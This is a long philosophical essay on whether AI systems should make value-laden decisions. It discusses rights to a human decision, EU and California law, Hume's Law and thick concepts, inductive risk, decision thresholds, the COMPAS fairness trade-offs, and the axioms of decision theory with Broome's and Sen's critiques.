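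Her standard would condemn much of what people do now. An insurance clerk who rejects forty claims in a morning isn't bearing much moral weight, and Susienka could reasonably say that this is wrong too. The harm from mistakes is a bigger problem for her. If the system judges better, insisting on a human decision means that some people will go to prison or die who otherwise would not have. They might have preferred accuracy to appreciation. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq suggested that people might be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Susienka doesn't claim that every important decision needs a human being, and would leave the boundaries to public debate.

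### Algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher built on Estlund's discussion of rule by experts to make a related argument about "algocracy", or government in which algorithms make or shape public decisions. He held that a legitimate procedure must produce good results and also allow people to take part in it and understand it. If the most accurate systems are too complicated for anyone to follow, a society may have to give up some legitimacy to get better decisions. He considered resisting such systems, which would mean losing their benefits, and finding ways for people to keep up with them, but doubted that either would fully solve the problem.

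The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof without fully understanding it could at least rely on the proof-checker. A defendant who received a sentence with a thousand pages of reasoning behind it would have no comparable check. She couldn't argue that the system had given her remorse too little weight if she didn't know how it had weighed her remorse.

Human officials can be opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers don't meet. A judge's stated reasons may not be what moved her, and nobody can inspect her brain to check. English and American juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts.

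This is a strong reply if reasons are meant to describe how a decision came about, but public reasons also commit the person who gives them. If a judge says that she reduced a sentence because the offender confessed, his lawyer can hold her to that reason on appeal and the next offender who confesses can cite it, even if she really reduced the sentence because she liked how he looked. An AI system's published reasons could have the same effect, provided that a court would overturn decisions that didn't fit them. Danaher's worry would then apply mainly to systems that give no reasons or whose reasons aren't binding. It would also still apply to the loss of participation, since people can participate in a decision that comes with no reasons, as they do on a jury.

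### Deference and disuse

Most people are comfortable believing a doctor about a rash, but many are uneasy about settling a moral question the same way. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it may be wrong. Instead of thinking the question through, she asks a reliable friend, who says it is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too.

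David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that someone deciding whether to support a war should defer to a friend he knows to be a more reliable judge of such questions. Relying on his own judgement would increase the risk of supporting an unjust war, and other people would bear that risk so that he could think for himself. This answer is persuasive when lives are at stake and the friend is known to be reliable, but an AI system's record in mathematics doesn't establish that it is reliable on moral questions. The answer is less persuasive for Eleanor, who has years to think about eating meat, or for a society that consulted the same adviser on everything.

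The harm from deferring may also grow over time. If practical wisdom comes from experience, as Aristotle thought, young doctors who never have to make hard choices about patients won't acquire it. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions lose some of their dignity, because they stop using abilities that let them take responsibility for their society.

There is some evidence that a more technical skill fades with disuse. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may also have changed. Finding growths is a perceptual skill, so whether moral judgement fades in the same way is still a guess.

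Losing moral judgement to machines would differ from losing other skills, because people would need it to notice that a system's values had gone wrong and to decide whether to go on using the system. Few shopkeepers can now add a long column of figures in their heads, but this does them no harm because other people can test whether a calculator works. A hospital could guard against the loss of moral judgement by having its doctors decide some cases alone, or record their own view before they see the system's. This would take time and lose some accuracy, but it would help the hospital detect problems with the system.

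### Where the law draws the line

Existing laws that require a human decision base that requirement mainly on how much the decision matters to the person affected, with little regard to whether it depends on values.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. When a decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore allows some decisions to be delegated to machines,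 but its safeguards are meant to keep someone answerable for them.

Whether Article 22 applies depends partly on the stakes. An automatic refusal of a loan is covered even if the bank applied a simple income rule, while a program that decides which of two charities to show first on a website probably isn't. The decision must also be "solely" automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise a lender could have avoided the rule by getting an employee to approve whatever the score implied.

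Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The article doesn't generally require a person to make each decision. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law of July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those for hiring, credit or the courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

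Article 14 is also based on stakes, since its stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Other parts of the Act come closer to regulating systems by the kind of decision they make. A listed system can avoid the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, and doesn't profile people. A recital, which explains the law but doesn't impose duties, says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. Researchers have since tested how language models decide legal cases, but the recital makes no exception for systems that decide them well.

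In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated management in October 2025, partly because it would have imposed duties on businesses using even harmless tools. The ban is based on what is at stake for the worker, since losing a job is serious however the employer decides. It applies whether the worker broke a precise rule about lateness or failed to show what the company considers a good attitude.

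A test based on stakes is easier to apply than one based on values, since a court can tell that someone has lost a job more easily than it can separate the facts in a decision from the values. But it can miss value judgements that are individually small. A system that ranks news stories for millions of readers constantly judges what deserves attention, and no single ranking affects any one reader enough for Article 22 to apply.

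## Whether the facts in a decision can be separated from the values

Lawmakers can look at the stakes of a decision instead of sorting its facts from its values, but people who want machines to find the means and humans to set the ends have to do the sorting. A hospital, for example, can't use Simon's distinction between factual and value premises unless it can tell which premises are which. Critics of this division of work say facts and values are too entangled to sort, and its defenders often reply with Hume's remark that no "ought" follows from an "is".

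The two sides are often arguing about different claims. Hume's claim is about which conclusions follow from which premises. The critics are attacking the claim that every statement is either factual or evaluative and none is both. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, and there are good reasons to do so.

### No "ought" from "is" alone

In the *Treatise*, Hume remarked that writers on morals would describe how things are for a while and then, without explanation, start describing how they ought to be. Philosophers have turned this into a rule about arguments, which they call Hume's Law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the rule is that a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs some evaluative content in its premises, even if nobody states it. (The rule leaves out trivial cases, such as inferring "either the hospital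 has one slot or it ought to treat B" from "the hospital has one slot".)

Suppose someone argues that the hospital ought to treat Patient B because B would gain 5 expected years and Patient A only 4. A person could accept both figures and reject the conclusion without making a logical mistake. The conclusion follows if the hospital ought to treat whoever would gain more years, but that extra premise is a value judgement. A Lean proof that the hospital ought to treat B would also need a starting assumption about what hospitals ought to do, and from the opposite assumption Lean would accept a proof that the hospital ought to treat A.

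So neither people nor machines can derive value judgements from proofs without value premises. People get their first value premises from upbringing, experience and arguments with each other, and a language model may pick some up from its training text. Hume's Law doesn't show whether the model's premises are good. It therefore isn't enough to prove that only humans can supply the ends.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

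The other claim, that every statement is either factual or evaluative, comes mainly from the logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s. They divided statements into those that are true or false by definition, those that people can test by observation, and those, including ethical statements, that make no real claim.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, accepted that people can usefully distinguish ethical judgements from other judgements, but objected to turning that distinction into a division of all possible statements. People can also distinguish chemical judgements from the rest, he argued, but nobody thinks that everything outside chemistry belongs to a single natural category.

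Putnam argued that the positivists were sure ethics contained no facts because they thought a fact was something an observer could confirm with the senses. Hume had held a similar view, arguing that nobody can observe the wrongness in an act of ingratitude. But science came to depend on electrons, which nobody can see either, so the positivists had to loosen their idea of a fact and lost their main reason for excluding ethics. Putnam added that scientists choose between theories partly for their simplicity and coherence, which are also values. This last point doesn't help much with the hospital's problem, because a physicist who prefers simple theories can hold any view about whose years matter more.

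His best evidence comes from ordinary words such as "cruel". If a parent asks what a child's teacher is like and is told that he is very cruel, she learns something about how the teacher behaves and also hears a criticism of him. But a historian can use the same word simply to describe a king whose cruelties provoked a rebellion. Philosophers call ideas like this thick concepts, and "brave", "generous", "rude" and "selfish" are other examples. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate something but hardly describe it.

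Defenders of a strict division have two main replies. John Mackie treated an act's cruelty as a plain natural fact, and its wrongness as something further. R. M. Hare thought people could split a word like "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude, and suggested that the description was something like causing deep suffering. Putnam answered that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without normally being cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. A person who had learned only the neutral description would get both cases wrong. Putnam concluded that to use the word well, people have to be able to see things, at least in imagination, from the point of view of those who object to cruelty.

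The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that thick concepts also refuted Hume's Law. She argued that if an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it is rude, and that anyone who accepts the description but denies the rudeness is inconsistent. An "ought"-like conclusion would then follow from a plain description. The usual reply, modelled on one of Hare's, is that by the same reasoning we could go from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd", and then to "this is bad in a way", although plenty of people accept the first statement and see nothing bad about the display.

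Putnam's argument doesn't help Foot, and it may even protect Hume's Law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, thick concepts threaten the law only if they are evaluative in meaning and a neutral description is enough to show that they apply. Foot needs both conditions to hold, but Putnam, like McDowell, denies that anyone can give such a description of cruelty. If Putnam is right, neutral premises about the surgeon can't establish whether the surgeon was cruel, so the concept of cruelty doesn't provide a route from "is" to "ought". Putnam himself had little sympathy for Hume's Law and thought it rested on an outdated theory of how ideas represent things. But the law could still be true for better reasons than Hume's.

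Thick concepts make it hard in practice to give a machine only the facts. If a school asks an AI system to flag cruel messages between pupils, the system has to tell two friends insulting each other for fun from a polite message meant to remind a girl that nobody will sit with her. To do this well, it must either make a value judgement or imitate the people who make them, even though anyone could score its output against teachers' labels, as in an ordinary sorting task. Hospital records are also full of thick concepts. A nurse who describes a patient as "neglected" or "difficult" is reporting both what she saw and what she thought of it.

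### How sure is sure enough

Values can also come into factual questions that contain no thick concepts. The best-known argument for this is in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner. He dismissed some easier arguments, such as that scientists choose which problems to study or have human prejudices, because an opponent could say that these choices come before the real scientific work or spoil it. His own argument is about the work itself:

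1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared a test meant to show that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison with one meant to show that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. People would rightly demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake about it could kill someone. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

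In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first step. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, her decision will be wrong for one of them. If she gives them both the probability, each can weigh the risks in their own case.

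Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability and the fact that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

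Rudner is right that anyone who reports a probability must decide when to stop checking it, and that the sensible time to stop depends on the stakes. But this gives the scientist's values a much smaller role than Rudner suggests. The difference between 0.95 and 0.951 will seldom matter to the doctor, but she will mind very much if the scientist decides for her that the vaccine is safe enough.

### Values that enter before the probability

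Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives a more practical answer to Jeffrey. Scientists take risks of error long before they have a result to report, so the people who use the result never get to weigh those risks.

Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours in their livers. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations produced different tumour counts from the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote, and described four votes out of seven as a "consensus".

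A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, so dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators may leave the public exposed. One who calls every doubtful growth malignant may lead regulators to impose unnecessary rules that industry has to pay for. Douglas argues that the pathologist has to consider which mistake would be worse. Hiding each rat's dioxin dose would help, because the errors might then be spread evenly across the groups. But the higher doses also caused liver damage that the pathologists could see on the slides, and most of the doubtful growths were in the rats given those doses.

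Douglas also discusses statistical significance, the standard researchers use to decide whether a difference between two groups is more than chance. A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Researchers need a better experiment to reduce both kinds of error, which can be expensive. A two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Predictive AI systems fit Jeffrey's proposal in one respect, since many of them produce a probability and someone else makes the decision. Douglas's argument still applies to the examples they learn from. If developers trained a program on the 1990 votes, a reported 0.30 chance of cancer would be something like a 0.30 chance that most such pathologists would call it cancer. A regulator could set her own threshold for that number, but she couldn't correct for the pathologists' leaning toward one diagnosis unless she knew about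 it.

However, Douglas doesn't think values can count as evidence. She agrees with Hempel that whether a result supports a hypothesis, given certain background assumptions, has nothing to do with what anyone values. A pathologist who hates the paper industry has no extra reason to believe that a growth is malignant. In Douglas's terms, values should play an indirect role here, by helping scientists decide how much evidence is enough. Her argument relies on a distinction between facts and values, because she has to ask separately how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

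Philosophers have moved towards her position. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view that science should be free of values seems to have lost support since 2000. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but argues that a version of his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments, because they can't in practice avoid value judgements.

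The argument also applies to conclusions about AI itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a competition in which computer models poorly predicted how people's lives would turn out. If researchers wrongly concluded that lives are hard to predict, governments might give up on policies that would have worked, and if they wrongly concluded the opposite, governments might spend money on systems that fail people. The hospital's board faces a similar choice when it asks whether a record in mathematics is enough evidence to trust a system's value judgements. The answer depends partly on what would happen to patients if the board were wrong, so the board should want far more evidence than someone asking the same system which film to watch.

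### Where the threshold comes from

When people know how much harm each possible mistake would do, they can calculate how sure they need to be before acting. Suppose a patient has an infection with probability *q*, and correct decisions do no harm. Let C1 be the harm from treating a patient who isn't infected, and C2 the harm from leaving an infected patient untreated.

If the doctor treats, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C1. If she doesn't treat, the expected cost is *q* × C2. She should treat when the first is smaller:

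(1 − *q*) × C1 < *q* × C2

which rearranges to:

*q* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Here is what that means for a patient whose chance of infection is 0.30.

| Cost of needless treatment (C1) | Cost of a missed infection (C2) | Threshold | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.70 | Treat |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Don't treat |

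Two doctors could agree about the patient's chances and still disagree about what to do. Better medical knowledge wouldn't settle their disagreement unless it changed the 0.30 or their understanding of what each mistake would do to the patient. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they don't need to agree on how to measure harm in general. For the bank with the suspicious card payment, if a fraud costs £200, the formula puts the threshold for refusing at about 9% when offending a customer costs £20, and at 33% when it costs £100.

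In criminal justice the ratio is much more controversial, because the two mistakes harm different people. A defendant suffers if a court wrongly treats him as dangerous, while somebody else suffers if it wrongly treats him as safe. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that the second mistake is 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as the first. By the formula, a ratio of 2.6 puts the threshold at 28% and a ratio of 15 puts it at about 6%. A defendant with a 20% chance of reoffending would therefore count as safe at a ratio of 2.6 but dangerous at a ratio of 15.

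This kind of value judgement matters less as predictions improve. If a test could tell the doctor for certain whether her patient was infected, any positive weights on the two errors would lead to the same decision. If the probability of infection were 0.99, she would treat him unless needless treatment were more than 99 times as bad as a missed infection. An AI system that predicts very well can therefore reduce how often people need to weigh one error against the other, but it can't determine whether 1.5 is the right weight for the hospital to use.

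### Why a risk score can't be fair in every way

Weighing errors becomes harder when a system makes them at different rates for different groups. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. They found that Black defendants who didn't go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who didn't to have had a high-risk score, and concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, its maker, replied that high-risk scores were about equally accurate for both groups.

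Chouldechova showed that both could be true, and that in these circumstances something like this was bound to happen. Her proof uses four quantities, each of which applies to one group at a time:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those the tool labels high-risk who do reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who don't reoffend whom the tool labels high-risk.
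- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who do reoffend whom the tool labels low-risk.

They are related by this equation:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting the people labelled high-risk. The tool correctly gives this label to *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct high-risk label, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the share of the group mistakenly labelled high-risk by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

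Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.8), and it misses 20% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.2). But half of the first group reoffend, compared with a fifth of the second.

| | First group (*p* = 0.5) | Second group (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
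| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as one in the second. The developers could lower the first group's rate to 5% to match the second group's, but if they also kept the PPV at 0.8, the tool would have to miss 400 of the 500 people in the first group who reoffend. They could instead raise the second group's rate to 20%. If the tool still caught 160 of that group's 200 reoffenders, it would label 160 harmless people high-risk instead of 40, and a high-risk label in that group would be right only half the time.

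The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate, or if the tool never labels a harmless person high-risk. Otherwise, any tool that catches some reoffenders must differ between the groups on at least one of the three measures. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova also mentions a related result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. When base rates differ, an imperfect score can't meet all three of these conditions: a given score means the same level of risk in each group, harmless people have the same average score in each group, and reoffenders have the same average score in each group.

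So someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most. A judge who reads the scores might care most about PPV, because she wants a high-risk label to mean the same thing whoever it describes. A man who would never have reoffended might care more about the false positive rate, because it is the share of people like him who are labelled high-risk anyway. Defenders of a single threshold can say that equalising the error rates would require treating two people with the same risk differently because of their race. Their opponents can reply that if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates partly measure policing, and the two people's actual risks may differ.

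The right choice may also depend on what the label is for. Some American courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra help to stay out of trouble, and a false positive does much less harm there than when it leads to a longer sentence. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Her proof contributes to a value judgement by showing that people can't have everything they might have wanted, but it doesn't show what they should give up.

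### Taking a working system apart

Computer scientists also disagree about whether facts and values can be separated. In *Atomist or Holist?*, Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) describe a split in data science between "atomists", who think facts and values are separate and should stay so, and "holists", who think they are inseparable and should be. The three say they disagree about this themselves.

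The atomists are right that people can ask how likely Patient B is to recover without asking whether she deserves the treatment, although the answer will depend on earlier choices, as the holists point out, such as what the hospital counted as recovery. But people may still be able to tell the facts from the values even if the two always come together, just as a shopkeeper can separate the price of a coat from the tax on it even though every customer pays both at once.

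How easily people can separate the facts from the values depends on the system. If a hospital buys a program that marks certain patients as urgent, the board can ask the developers what outcome the program predicts, who labelled the examples, where they set the threshold and which measure of fairness they checked. The developers chose all of these, whether or not they saw the choices as value judgements, and the board could ask them to change some.

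Facts and values are harder to separate when a language model reads a patient's notes and recommends treatment, because nobody may ever have set a threshold for it. The board could still estimate the model's implicit threshold by giving it the same case many times and changing only the stated chance of infection. If the model recommended treatment whenever that chance was above 0.20, and never below it, then by the formula it would be acting as though a missed infection were four times as bad as a needless treatment. The doctors and patients could then discuss whether four was the right number. If the recommendations were inconsistent instead, or changed when a nurse's note called the patient "difficult", the board would have found a different problem, which it could easily have missed by checking only whether the model's diagnoses were correct.

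## Whether decision theory leaves the choice of ends outside reason

A hospital board turns choices into numbers when it infers from a model's recommendations that the model treats a missed infection as four times as bad as a needless treatment. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved under what conditions such numbers can represent a chooser's preferences. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, still builds on their theorem. It gives the most exact support for the view that we can use reason to choose means but not ends, because its rules require preferences to be consistent with one another but don't restrict what anyone may prefer.

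### Four axioms and what they prove

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: given any two options, you prefer one of them or you are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then you like C at least as much as A.
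- Continuity: if you rank B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that you like exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if you like B at least as much as A, you also like a given chance of B at least as much as the same chance of A, provided that both lotteries have the same alternative prize.

Crossing a road carries a tiny risk of death. Most people who reject continuity because they think they would never risk death for $10 would still cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

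Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose you would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam has a utility of 0, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75.

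You could also give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then get 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, because they differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as big as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But the second scale doesn't show that Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam.

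The axioms don't require preferences to be decent. An arsonist who likes large fires best, small fires next and no fire least might have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. He should then prefer a 70% chance of a large fire to the certainty of a small one, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. If he chose the small fire, a decision theorist could tell him he had made a mistake, but the axioms would give her no grounds to object to his wanting a fire.

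The usual argument for transitivity, the money pump argument, also requires no judgement of ends. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If she starts with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. She now has A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle. This shows that she does badly by her own standards.

### Maurice's holidays

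In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks no preference is ever irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks some combinations are irrational, such as circular ones. Most decision theorists who think reason can't assess ends are moderates. Broome argues that their position is unstable, using the example of a man called Maurice.

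*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, whereas choosing Rome instead would only make him cultured.

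His preferences go round in a circle, yet he doesn't seem irrational. The usual solution is to describe his options more finely. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another. Maurice then has four outcomes in a consistent order:

1. Home, without cowardice
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, with cowardice

This also explains why the money pump argument doesn't obviously work against Maurice. Suppose he pays to swap Rome for home, and someone then offers him a mountaineering trip. The offer makes staying home cowardly, so he may pay to go on the trip instead, but only because the offer has changed what he had. The argument works only after people agree on which outcomes are the same.

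Broome objects that anyone could use this solution. If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, she can say that "A when the alternative was B" differs from "A when the alternative was C". Her preferences then no longer form a circle, and since anyone can do the same, no pattern of preferences can break the rule.

So transitivity has force only if some differences between outcomes don't count. Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home would be cowardly, that makes it worse, and Maurice may treat it as a separate outcome. A different brochure colour wouldn't justify this. But ruling out a preference based on the brochure's colour means judging what is worth caring about, and moderate Humeans say reason can't do that. Broome concluded that they must either become extreme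 Humeans or stop being Humeans.

The same difficulty arises for independence. In a well-known example by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose twice between lotteries with 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice, option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
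| Second choice, option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people pick option 2 the first time and option 1 the second time. But the two choices differ only in what tickets 35–100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option. The independence axiom therefore requires picking the same option both times. Broome suggested that winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed $2,400 might be a worse outcome than just winning nothing, perhaps because of regret. If so, these people haven't broken the axiom, but somebody has to decide whether regret is a good enough reason to count the outcomes as different.

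### Whether the Humean can answer Broome

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that decision theory already assumes a description of the outcomes that includes everything the person cares about. Maurice can't invent new distinctions after his preferences are shown to be circular, because if he cared about cowardice, it was part of his outcomes from the start. On this view, a separate theory has to work out the right description.

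James Dreier offered the Humean a stricter test in 1996. If Maurice's ranking is genuine, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to going mountaineering. He can never act on this preference, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available. But he can ask what he would choose if he could stay at home without cowardice. If he would still go mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent.

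Filipović argues that neither reply rules out enough, using the example of Herb, who wants only the best return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about which company appears beside which. These pairings matter to him, so he can list them in his description, and he may also have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier's test requires.

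The Humean has a better answer to Herb than Filipović allows. If Herb wants only a good return, the pairings make no difference to that aim, so his choices are mistakes about means. Someone who cares about the pairings for their own sake is a harder case. A Humean must call that person's preferences consistent, however silly they seem, and can't call them irrational without judging an end. So consistency is still a useful test for people who know what they care about, but it can't show that they care about the wrong things.

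Broome's own proposal is difficult to apply. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice but would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. Filipović points out that it is hard to say whether this feeling makes the outcome worse until we know whether it is reasonable to mind it. He suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity applies in some areas of life but not in others, though someone would still have to decide which. A share trader, for example, might have to obey it while a man choosing a holiday need not.

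### Sen's last apple

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, argued in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent by looking only at the choices. In his example, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. This breaks a standard rule that someone who picks an option from a large set should still pick it when other options are removed. But the guest is just being polite by leaving the last apple.

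Mamou describes another of Sen's examples, in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but the small apple over the big one. An observer who thought she wanted only to eat well would call her preferences circular.

Sometimes the chooser also learns something from the options. In another example of Sen's, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea would be the same, but the offer of cocaine would change what the guest thinks of the host.

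More generally, Sen argued that two choices conflict only in relation to something the chooser is trying to do, whereas two statements can contradict each other on their own. This is a serious problem for economists who wanted to define preferences as whatever people choose, without asking about their aims. It also affects Kahneman's proposal for a program that learns from a person's choices and leaves out the inconsistency. Such a program might remove the choices the guest made out of politeness as well as his mistakes.

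Sen's argument is less damaging to Hume. An observer has to know the polite guest's aim to judge whether he is consistent, but doesn't have to approve of it. A guest who aimed to avoid taking fruit from a bowl with an odd number of pieces would make the same choices, and they would be just as consistent. So the argument shows that consistency depends on ends, but not that reason can assess them. It challenges Hume only if we add Broome's claim that some aims are too arbitrary to make a pattern of choices rational.

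### When neither option is better

Completeness is the most doubtful of the four axioms. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity.

*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) illustrates the idea with a woman choosing between careers in music and accountancy. Accountancy would give her more financial security and music more artistic pleasure. After careful thought, she judges that neither career is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to one should make it the better choice. But an extra $500 a year from accountancy doesn't settle the matter, so they weren't equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

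The argument shows at most that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't clearly apply. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, set out several explanations:

- The options are on a par, as Chang believes.
- The options are incomparable, so no comparison between them holds at all. Joseph Raz took this view.
- "Better" is vague, as "bald" is. Broome holds that some ways of making the word precise would favour music and others accountancy.
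- One career is in fact better or they are exactly equal, but the woman doesn't know which.

Chang argues against incomparability by imagining a novelist and a poet, neither of whom is the better writer. She then imagines a series of novelists, each slightly worse than the one before, ending with a terrible one. The terrible novelist is clearly worse than the poet, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. If that is right, the original novelist and the poet must be comparable too.

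Critics question this argument, which looks rather like the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet after enough removals the heap is gone. The vagueness reading has the advantage of not needing a new kind of comparison, but its defenders must explain why careful people often feel sure that neither career is better, and not just that the word "better" is vague.

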